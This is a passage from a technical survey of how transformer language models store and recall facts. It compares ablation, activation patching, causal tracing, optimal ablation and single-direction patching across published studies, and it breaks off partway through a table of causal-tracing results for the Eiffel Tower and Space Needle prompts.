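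Garcia and colleagues measure success by the margin, the score of the right answer minus that of its closest competitor. The margin combines a signal from the fact itself with cross-talk from other facts. In the example with France and Italy, the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −0.6, so the margin is 0.4. An MLP can do better than a plain matrix because it multiplies its inputs together or applies a nonlinear function to them before adding them up. The simplest construction in the paper approximately squares the overlap between keys, which reduces an overlap of 0.6 to 0.36 and raises the margin to 0.64. With random keys and values, this lets the number of stored facts grow with the number of parameters at the best possible rate. The 2024 construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the most efficient version.

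Inside a transformer, attention supplies a noisy version of the key, so a barely positive margin is not enough. When the researchers inserted trained MLPs into a small transformer, it recalled the facts reliably only once the margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues had similarly found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how easily the rest of the transformer can use them.

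Garcia and colleagues also show that any MLP can be rewritten as an associative memory over a set of examples. If the MLP turns input $x_i$ into output $y_i$ for $F$ examples, then for every input $z$,

$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\,K(x_i, z),$$

where $K$ measures the similarity of the neuron activations for $x_i$ and $z$, after a correction for how the neurons vary together. This is exact, but it is weaker evidence about storage than it may seem. The identity holds for any set of examples varied enough for that correction to exist, including examples that have nothing to do with facts. It therefore can't show that training built the MLP out of one term per fact.

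### Facts in the subject's embedding

All these constructions store facts in an MLP or in attention. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found a different arrangement in one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. The models learned an embedding for each subject containing the sum of all its answers, and the MLP selected the answer that matched the relation in the prompt.

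To test whether the MLP itself stored the facts, the researchers froze a trained model and invented a new set of facts. They calculated new subject embeddings to encode the new answers but left the MLP unchanged. The model gave the new answers with substantial accuracy and no further training, which would have been impossible if the MLP itself had stored the old facts.

Models trained with their embeddings fixed at random values also learned the facts, but they needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations, compared with 128 when the embeddings could change. Linear maps could no longer decode the answers from the subject embeddings, so the facts had to be in the other weights. The same kind of model can therefore store the same kind of facts in different places, depending on which weights are trained.

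When the embeddings were too small for all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were answers about the right subject but the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. This fits the idea that a subject's answers share one vector and the MLP sometimes fails to separate them.

The evidence from real language models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the answer's first token from the vector at the subject's last token in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the map for the best layer ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested, while always guessing the most common answer was right 14% to 18% of the time. The maps were much more accurate in the middle and upper layers than at the input. Names in real text often take several tokens, so no single token's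 embedding can hold a person's facts, and the model's layers have to build an equivalent vector first.

### A search neuron by neuron

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer how early layers build that vector. They studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes with two-token names, they reduced the early processing to five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, which still identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

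The researchers first tested the simplest hypothesis they could think of. Perhaps certain neurons fire only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and each such neuron adds everything the model has learned about Michael Jordan. To measure whether a neuron detects the combination, they used

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B),$$

where $E$ is the neuron's average activation, $A$ means that the first name is "Michael" and $B$ that the surname is "Jordan". A neuron that fires at strength 1 only for the full name scores $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. A neuron that just adds 1 for each matching name scores $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. Among neurons that directly influenced the sport, the median neuron's own activation function accounted for only about 23% of its score. Earlier layers had already done most of the work of combining the names.

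Two other predictions failed. If the MLPs worked independently, cutting the connections between them should not have reduced performance, but it clearly did. If the same neurons supplied every fact about Jordan, ablating a neuron should have affected all those facts similarly. But when the researchers ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effects on nine facts about him, the effects were almost uncorrelated from one fact to another, except for the years of his NBA draft and an Olympic Games.

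In this last result, different neurons mattered for different facts about the same man, as we would expect if each fact had its own small set of neurons. The result is therefore not evidence that facts lack a location. It does fit poorly with the idea that one neuron gives access to everything about a person, as Yona and colleagues' entity cells seem to in Qwen2.5-7B.

The search found one neuron that distinguished baseball players from other athletes fairly well. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron responded to baseball players in general, and also to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links". A second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, which later layers look up. The strict form of this hypothesis failed because the athlete's sport could already be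 partly decoded from the early layers. A looser form was not ruled out, mainly because it was hard to disprove.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the mechanism. Their failure is informative because they had chosen a simple question with three possible answers. But they studied only one type of fact in one model, and failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that there isn't one.

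### Several paths through the layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which whole layers, rather than which neurons, have to process the subject before the model can answer. It uses 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, all with single-token answers that the model got right.

Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The first operation, called lock, copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after layer $\ell$ into every later layer at the same positions:

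$$h_e^{(\ell+k)} \leftarrow h_e^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0.$$

The other tokens continue as normal and can attend to the locked vectors. The necessary processing of the subject ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German". On average, this was layer 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen.

The second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The subject's embedding goes into the first layer on a chosen list, and each listed layer passes its output directly to the next listed layer. Every skipped layer receives activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers are unnecessary. The search starts at the embedding and repeatedly jumps as far ahead as it can without changing the answer. In one example, jumping to layer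 5 produced "English", while jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 preserved "German".

This gives the primary path. To find an alternative, Hochman and colleagues ran the same search without requiring it to stop where the primary path ended. They found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The table gives the averages, counting the embedding as one step.

| Model and path | Last layer needed | Steps |
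|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, primary | 4.61 | 5.91 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, alternative | 13.93 | 9.47 |
| Qwen3 8B, primary | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| Qwen3 8B, alternative | 18.06 | 10.47 |

In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skipped at least one layer, but in LLaMA only 33.1% did. Two-thirds of LLaMA's primary paths were unbroken runs of early layers, so the "non-contiguous" in the paper's title is a poor description of how that model usually processes a subject.

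The vector at the end of a path is also not always enough on its own. When the researchers gave it to all the later layers but replaced all earlier activations at the subject with those from the other prompt, the model failed on 44.5% of LLaMA's primary paths and 56.1% of Qwen's. In many cases, later words must therefore take information from the subject partway along the path as well as at its end. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the first part of the primary path also worked when combined with the last part of the alternative path.

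Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers. Their experiments show that processing is spread across layers, but not that storage is. For example, a layer that joins "Angela" to "Merkel" would be necessary on every path even if it stored nothing about languages. They acknowledge that some layers on a path may only transform the vector so that other layers can use it.

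The researchers don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths in normal runs or whether they are leftovers from training that work only under intervention. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the last vector on the path instead of misleading activations, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, almost four layers later, while the primary paths hardly changed. But a greedy search can miss valid paths, so there may be more redundancy than it found.

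### Self-repair after ablation

Other experiments show that later layers can adjust when an earlier one stops contributing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared a layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. On 1,209 CounterFact prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, the logit usually fell by less than the direct contribution, even though the replacement could also disrupt later layers.

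After researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted the answer was gone.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating an attention layer that normally adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The developers trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout did not cause the compensation.

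McGrath and colleagues ablated layers only at the final position, so their results concern how the model produces the answer there and don't show that it stores a second copy of the fact. Compensation was also incomplete, so ablation can still detect important layers, though it underestimates their importance.

A related process occurs without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open-weight model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, so for two contributions of equal size, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Interventions on layers showed that the correction grew with the size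 of the previous layer's contribution.

The study did not test factual recall, but its results complicate the idea that each layer only enriches the subject's vector. One layer may write something related to the answer, and the next may remove it. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the model family on which Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing may be an unusually simple case.

### Answers as sums

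Even an undisturbed model may not depend on any one component to choose the answer. In *Summing Up The Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda used direct logit attribution to study prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B. They split each attention head's contribution according to the tokens it came from, and found four kinds of component acting at the final position:

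- Subject heads read the subject and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", whatever the prompt asks.
- Relation heads read the relation and promote many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs also promote many answers that fit the relation.

Suppose subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". Together they give "Italy" 4 and the others 2, whereas either group alone would leave "Italy" tied with another word. The real heads also made the errors this account predicts, such as a subject head promoting "basketball" on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country.

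This differs from the last stage of Geva and colleagues' account, in which attention uses the relation to extract the right fact, but it is only weak evidence that the fact has no single place. Patching the main relation heads with activations from other prompts did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads carry no information about the Colosseum. They help the model name a country, but the link between the Colosseum and Italy must reach the answer through the subject heads or the mixed heads. Those heads read the link from the subject's vector, where earlier layers may have put it. Chughtai and colleagues therefore show that several components jointly determine the answer, which is compatible with the fact being stored in one of many possible places.

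### Distributed does not mean unlocatable

The associative memory also provides the best reply to the sceptics. No neuron in the example belongs only to France's capital, but the matrix contains a term that does, $v_1 k_1^{\top}$. Subtracting it leaves

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

France's key now gives (0, 0.6), so Paris is gone, while Italy's key gives (0, 1), so Rome remains at full strength. Zeroing the first neuron had also removed Paris, but it damaged Rome. The fact's location is a direction in weight space rather than a neuron.

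The constructed MLPs support the same point on a larger scale. Dugan and colleagues replaced the MLP in a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts. Without further training, the transformer produced the new facts accurately, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. We therefore know which component held the new facts, even though they shared its weights.

This is much harder in a pretrained model. Researchers don't know the keys and values in advance, and a subject passes through several nonlinear layers, each of which may hold part of what the model needs. Still, Elhelo and colleagues' masks removed some facts with little damage to others, although the components involved varied with the format of the question. Hochman and colleagues' primary paths also end, on average, in the first quarter of the model. Both results would be unlikely if every fact were spread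 evenly through all the weights.

Redundancy is a more serious problem than overlap, because deleting one copy of a fact does little if the model has another. The alternative paths look like evidence of extra copies, and Hochman and colleagues suggest that having several necessary steps could explain why the best layers for editing a fact are often not the ones found by tracing. But both paths might only produce a vector that identifies Angela Merkel. The same later weights, acting at the last token, could then supply "German", much as the upper layers supplied new film facts in Nief and colleagues' grafting experiments. The model would then have two ways to recognise Merkel but only one stored link to her language. The researchers could make LLaMA spell out the subject's full name from vectors along only 12.9% of primary paths and 9.1% of alternative ones. These low rates count somewhat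 against this explanation, but a vector can identify a person without containing her name in a form that this test can recover.

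## What each kind of intervention proves

When a model can recall a fact in more than one way, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the model by deleting components and by restoring them, and both conclusions can be right. A toy model with two components shows when this happens.

### One example for every method

Suppose components A and B each write 1 in the clean run, where the model gives the right answer, and 0 in the corrupted run. A later component combines the two numbers into a score for the answer. It could do this in at least three ways:

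- OR: the score is min(1, A + B), so one component is enough.
- AND: the score is max(0, A + B − 1), so the model needs both.
- Sum: the score is (A + B)/2, so each component supplies half.

All three rules give a score of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows what researchers would measure for A, and the results for B are the same.

| Measurement for A | OR | AND | Sum |
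|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall in the score after ablating A in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rise in the score after restoring A alone in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With OR, ablating A leaves a score of min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so A looks irrelevant. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run gives min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, so A looks like the whole explanation. A is in fact sufficient but not necessary. With AND, ablating A reduces the score to max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but restoring A alone also gives 0, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

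In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the same two gates to explain why the two directions of patching are not symmetric. They suggest that in real transformers, an attention head that depends on an earlier head can behave like an AND gate, and a head with a backup can behave like an OR gate.

In the clean run with OR, the gradient is 0 because A + B is 2, above the cap of 1, so slightly reducing A changes nothing. Attribution patching with this gradient agrees with ablation. If it used the gradient from the corrupted run, it would agree with restoration.

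Integrated gradients raise both components together from 0 to 1 and average the slope along the way. With OR, the slope is 1 until each component reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, and with AND it is the reverse. The average is 0.5 either way, so the method shows that A contributes but not whether it is necessary or sufficient. The result also depends on the path. Dai and colleagues' version changes one neuron at a time, so it would match ablation and give A a score of 0 with OR and 1 with AND.

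A lens applied directly to A would return 1 in the clean run under all three rules, because its output doesn't depend on how the later component uses A.

Before comparing two published results, we need to know whether each one restored part of the model's computation or removed it. Causal tracing restores activations, while attention knockout and the suppression of knowledge neurons are forms of removal. A layer that has a large effect in causal tracing but not under ablation may be one of several layers that are each enough for recall on their own. The opposite pattern suggests that the layer works only in combination with others. In GPT-2 XL, for example, restoring several MLP layers together recovered more than the sum of their separate effects, as we would expect if they acted like an AND gate. If they acted like an OR gate, restoring them together would recover less than the sum.

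*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends testing in both directions and combining the results. This finds A and B under all three rules, but it can still miss components when a fact is more widely distributed. Suppose there are four components and any two are enough, so that the score is A + B + C + D − 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Ablating one component leaves the score at 1, restoring one leaves it at 0, and both gradients are 0. Only integrated gradients detect the components, giving each a score of 0.25. To find them by intervention, researchers would have to ablate or restore groups, and 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs.

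### Values the model never produces

In the toy model, A only writes 0 or 1, but researchers who steer a model often use more extreme values. With OR, setting A to −1 gives min(1, −1 + 1) = 0, so the answer disappears even though A is not necessary. With AND, setting A to 2 in the corrupted run gives max(0, 2 + 0 − 1) = 1, so the answer returns even though A is not sufficient at its normal strength. The steering experiments on entity cells and groups of neurons have the same limitation.

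Values like −1 and 2 are off-distribution, meaning they fall outside the range the model produces on real inputs. Ordinary ablations can create the same problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can harm the answer. Deletion removes information about the prompt, and only this effect measures what the component was contributing. Spoofing adds false information, so the model treats the prompt as a different one or has to process a combination that never occurred in training.

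The main kinds of ablation carry different risks of spoofing:

- Zero ablation uses a value that the component may never output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, calls it off-distribution by construction.
- Mean ablation uses the average over a dataset. An average of activations for Paris, Rome and Tokyo may resemble none of them. If A writes 1 on half of the prompts, its mean is 0.5, and mean ablation lowers the AND score to 0.5 instead of 0.
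- Resample ablation uses the activation from a random prompt. The value is realistic, but the combination may not be, since an MLP output about Japan can end up in a run where every other component is processing France.
- Counterfactual ablation uses a closely matched prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". The two prompts share most of their information, which reduces the conflict, but the model still receives information about two landmarks.

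*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues' argument that replacing activations with zeros or means takes a model too far from activations that could really occur. Using activations from counterfactual prompts avoids most of this problem, but someone has to design the prompts for each task. The replacement can also retain useful information, because it still depends on the original prompt.

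The choice of counterfactual prompt also determines which property researchers are testing. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. Patching misses any component that behaves the same on both prompts. For example, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" would miss the components that make the model name a country, even if the answer depends on them.

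They also warn that a rise in the logit difference can be misleading when researchers restore activations. In the corrupted run, a wrong answer, such as "Paris" for the Colosseum, usually has the higher logit. A patch that damages the model can lower the logit of "Paris" and so raise the logit difference without making "Rome" any more likely. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

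### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing the activation with whichever constant does the least harm. For a component $\mathcal{A}$, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them.

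The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular one. Zero, mean and resample ablation also use replacements that do not depend on the prompt, and on average they do at least as much harm as the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any additional harm must come from spoofing.

The comparison used attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task, with sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, the second column gives the harm under optimal ablation as a percentage of the harm under each method. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched that of counterfactual ablation, where 1 is a perfect match.

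| Method | Optimal ablation's harm, relative to this method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero, mean or resample ablation comes from damage caused by the replacement. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently, so it could lead researchers to different parts of the model.

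The choice of ablation also affects how good a circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the circuit that other researchers had found by hand for this task. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections had 84% to 85% less loss than the manual one. A circuit that is largely right can therefore get a low faithfulness score because of the replacement values used outside it.

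However, optimal ablation can make an important component look useless. If the correct answer to every test prompt is "Paris", the best constant for a late MLP is one that pushes the output towards "Paris", and the ablated model gets every answer right. The test set therefore needs facts with many different answers. A similar problem arises with AND if A and B always agree. Fixing A at 1 makes the score max(0, 1 + B − 1) = B, which is always correct. Optimal ablation would then give A no importance, although the model fails whenever A writes 0. The method measures how much information the model would lose without a component, which can differ from how much the model relies on it.

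Finding the constant also takes a lot of compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains each constant for up to 1,000 steps on batches of 20 prompts, so a single component can require forward and backward passes on up to 20,000 prompts.

Li and Janson applied the same idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. On facts held out from training, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise.

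The peak is higher partly because the constant was trained to make restoration work as well as possible. That training can't explain the low values in the middle layers, so the sharper contrast between layers is probably real. The contrast applies to attention at the last token, where the model extracts the answer, and doesn't show where the model stores it.

### The dispute over patching a single direction

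The smallest partial swap between two runs changes an activation along only one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the activations in two runs, the patched activation is

$$h' = h^A + (v \cdot h^B - v \cdot h^A)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that patching along $v$ can change the answer as intended even when the model does not use that direction. If so, a successful patch is not enough to show that the model represents the relevant information along $v$.

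Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. It computes three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The value $h_1$ is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ is dormant because it is always 0 in normal runs, but changing it would change the output. Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output.

Suppose we patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. Patching $h_3$ gives an output of 5, as it should. But patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5, because it changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs to activate $h_2$, although the network uses neither unit to copy $x$.

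MLPs have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the activation space's dimensions are disconnected from the output. To detect the problem, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch again, and they also patch the whole MLP.

On the name-copying task, a direction in the layer 8 MLP was trained to switch the information about the names' positions. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after its disconnected part was removed. Patching the whole MLP raised the logit difference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, lowering the logit difference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

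The pattern was stronger for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

The best evidence for their argument comes from the name-copying task, where they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that worked. That success can't show that the MLP had learned anything about names.

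In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that real representations will usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so a test that penalises this can reject a correct explanation. Some of them developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train their directions.

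The test rejects even the right direction in the copying network, $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the intended change from 1 to 5.

However, this figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. If we stretch it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the right direction passes, but so does the illusory one. Only one direction in this network, $(0, 2, 1)$, affects the output, and the connected parts of both vectors lie along it, so the network is too small for this test to distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden coordinates can make the illusory direction the faithful one.

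Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's top choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a model can lose half of its logit difference without changing its answer if it was almost undecided. But the average logit difference here was about 3.5, which favours the right name by 33 to 1, so the model was not almost undecided. A 46.7% fall would reduce those odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though the patch rarely changed the answer.

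Wu and colleagues' objection to the factual experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With only one pair to fit, it is easy to find a direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome", and that direction may not work for other landmarks. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others. The name-copying experiment does not have this weakness, because Makelov and colleagues tested its direction on new names and sentences.

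The two groups agree on most of what happens in GPT-2 small. Both find little information about name position in the layer 8 MLP and a good direction for it in the residual stream. Intervening along that residual stream direction changed the model's choice in 70% to 75% of cases. They disagree about whether the MLP direction is an illusion or a real but unimportant part of the network.

Changing a model's answer by intervening along one direction in an MLP is weak evidence that the MLP supplies the fact. The evidence is stronger if patching the whole MLP also changes the answer and the direction works on facts outside its training set. Makelov and colleagues expect fewer false results in the residual stream, because every update at a token position has to pass through it. Gurnee and colleagues made their J-lens swaps there.

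### Storing a fact or passing it on

None of the tests on A and B distinguishes a component that stores a fact from one that passes it on. Suppose A now stores the fact and writes 1, B copies A's output to the last position, and the score equals B. Ablating either component destroys the answer. Restoring B in the corrupted run recovers the answer, and so does restoring A, because B copies the restored value. The gradient and integrated gradients are both 1 for each component.

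Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar case for the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring that neuron alone is sufficient to bring back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects what the earlier components did. The neuron still can't detect the phrase without the head.

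Suppose component A stores a fact and component B only copies it. Testing other facts can reveal B's role if B copies those too, but a component that stores many facts can give the same result. Weight grafting can separate the two roles when researchers have a copy of the model from before it learned the fact. Putting A's new weights into that copy transfers the fact, while putting in only B's does not.

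The table applies these distinctions to the main families of methods. "If checked" means researchers have to repeat the test on other facts. Compute figures are for one prompt and exclude the initial clean and corrupted runs, except where the table includes them.

| Method | What it changes | Tests necessity | Tests sufficiency | Tests specificity | Separates storage from passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
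| Ablation, or patching corrupted activations into a clean run | Activations | Yes, but backups can hide it | No | If checked | No | 1 forward pass per component |
| Optimal ablation | Activations | Only for information the rest of the model lacks | No | If checked | No | Up to 20,000 forward and backward passes to train each constant in *MIB* |
| Restoring clean activations, including causal tracing | Activations | No | Yes, with the rest of the model working | If checked | No | 1 forward pass per component |
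| Attention knockout | Attention connections | Yes, for a route | No | If checked | Tests passage only | 1 forward pass per blocked route |
| Attribution patching and RelP | Nothing | Estimate | Only with gradients from the corrupted run | If checked | No | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass for all components |
| Integrated gradients | Activations, in small steps | Mixed with sufficiency | Mixed with necessity | If checked | No | About 10 to 20 forward and backward passes, or that many per neuron if each changes alone |
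| Lenses and direct logit attribution | Nothing | No | No | No | No | 1 forward pass, plus any fitting of the lens |
| Steering and swaps | Neurons or directions | No | Only at the chosen strength | If checked | No | 1 forward pass per strength |
| Learned masks | Neurons and heads | Yes | Yes, by activation patching | Yes | Partly | About 10 GPU hours per fact |
| Weight grafting | Weights at chosen tokens | Yes, by leaving weights out | Yes | If checked | Yes, for newly learned facts | 1 forward pass per graft, after fine-tuning |
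| Parameter decomposition | Parts of weight matrices | Yes | Yes | If checked | Not yet tested on facts | A separate training run for each model |
| Rewriting a fact in the weights | Weight matrix | No | Only for producing the new answer | If checked | Not by itself | A separate calculation for each fact |

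## Do the methods point to the same place?

When two studies use different methods and locate recall in different layers, the difference could be due to the model, the facts or the metric as easily as the method. The useful evidence therefore comes from studies that run several methods on the same model and facts. Barez and colleagues treat agreement between attribution scores and interventions as a separate test from stability under paraphrase, since a method can pass one and fail the other.

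### Three methods in two diffusion models

The closest agreement comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026), which studied LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5.

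Park and Jo took 1,209 facts compiled by Meng and colleagues and kept those that each model answered correctly. They added eight mask tokens to each prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask. They then compared three methods on the MLPs at the subject's last token:

- Causal tracing corrupted the subject with noise and restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.
- Knockout set the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers to zero in a clean run.
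- Gradient attribution applied attribution patching to each layer's whole MLP output, with zero as the replacement.

They averaged the size of the attribution scores over facts and combined them over the same ten-layer windows. The table gives rank correlations with causal tracing across windows. The last row compares tracing with the success of edits made at each group of four layers.

| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
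|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MLP knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

All three methods gave their highest scores in the early to middle layers. This is good evidence that removing activations and restoring them can identify the same region. The results could easily have differed, because backup components can compensate for removed activations.

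However, the correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so the scores change gradually. Two methods whose scores both decline towards the later layers will correlate strongly even if they disagree about which early layer matters most. Attribution also estimates the effect of zeroing the same outputs that knockout zeroes, so some agreement between those two methods is expected.

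In Dream, edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already faded, which explains the correlation of 0.33. But an edit's success depends on the length of the new answer and how the edit was fitted, as well as on its location. When the new answer had four tokens instead of one, success at the same layers fell from 0.92 to 0.27 in LLaDA and from 0.97 to 0.34 in Dream. Park and Jo had fitted these edits only to fully masked answers. Fitting them to partly filled-in answers as well raised success on four-token answers to 0.73 in LLaDA and 0.80 in Dream.

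### Why this agreement may not carry over

Two methods can identify the same layer but different neurons within it. For example, if each method selected 100 of the 14,336 MLP neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at random, the two sets would share fewer than one neuron on average. Park and Jo's attribution method gives each layer's MLP a single score, so their results can't show whether the methods identify the same neurons.

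*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap between selected neurons directly, for two reasons. When neurons' activations are correlated, a small set can predict an output very well without being the only set that does. A classifier trained on one dataset may also work on another even if a new search there would select different neurons.

The agreement may not extend to autoregressive models either, which generate text from left to right. Park and Jo ran causal tracing on two comparable autoregressive models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found the same early MLP site at the subject's last token. But they ran attribution and knockout only on LLaDA and Dream, so their results don't show whether those methods would also identify that site in autoregressive models.

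One reason for doubt is that a diffusion model's subject vector can contain information from words after the subject, including those that express the relation.

The tracing effect was also weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. For facts the models gave a probability of at least 0.9, restoring the best window recovered 49% of the lost probability in LLaDA, compared with 86% in Llama, and 67% in Dream, compared with 93% in Qwen. Removal and restoration could agree in one model but not in another if the models differ in how many components can supply the same information.

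Even among diffusion models, the site varies. In the 355-million-parameter DiffuGPT-m, tracing peaked at the subject's first token, but edits worked best at its last token. Edits succeeded 91% of the time there, compared with 62% at the first token.

### The same fact in different words

A single method can also give inconsistent results. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool for tracing and editing facts, which they used to run causal tracing on several wordings of the same fact in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

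| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---:|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

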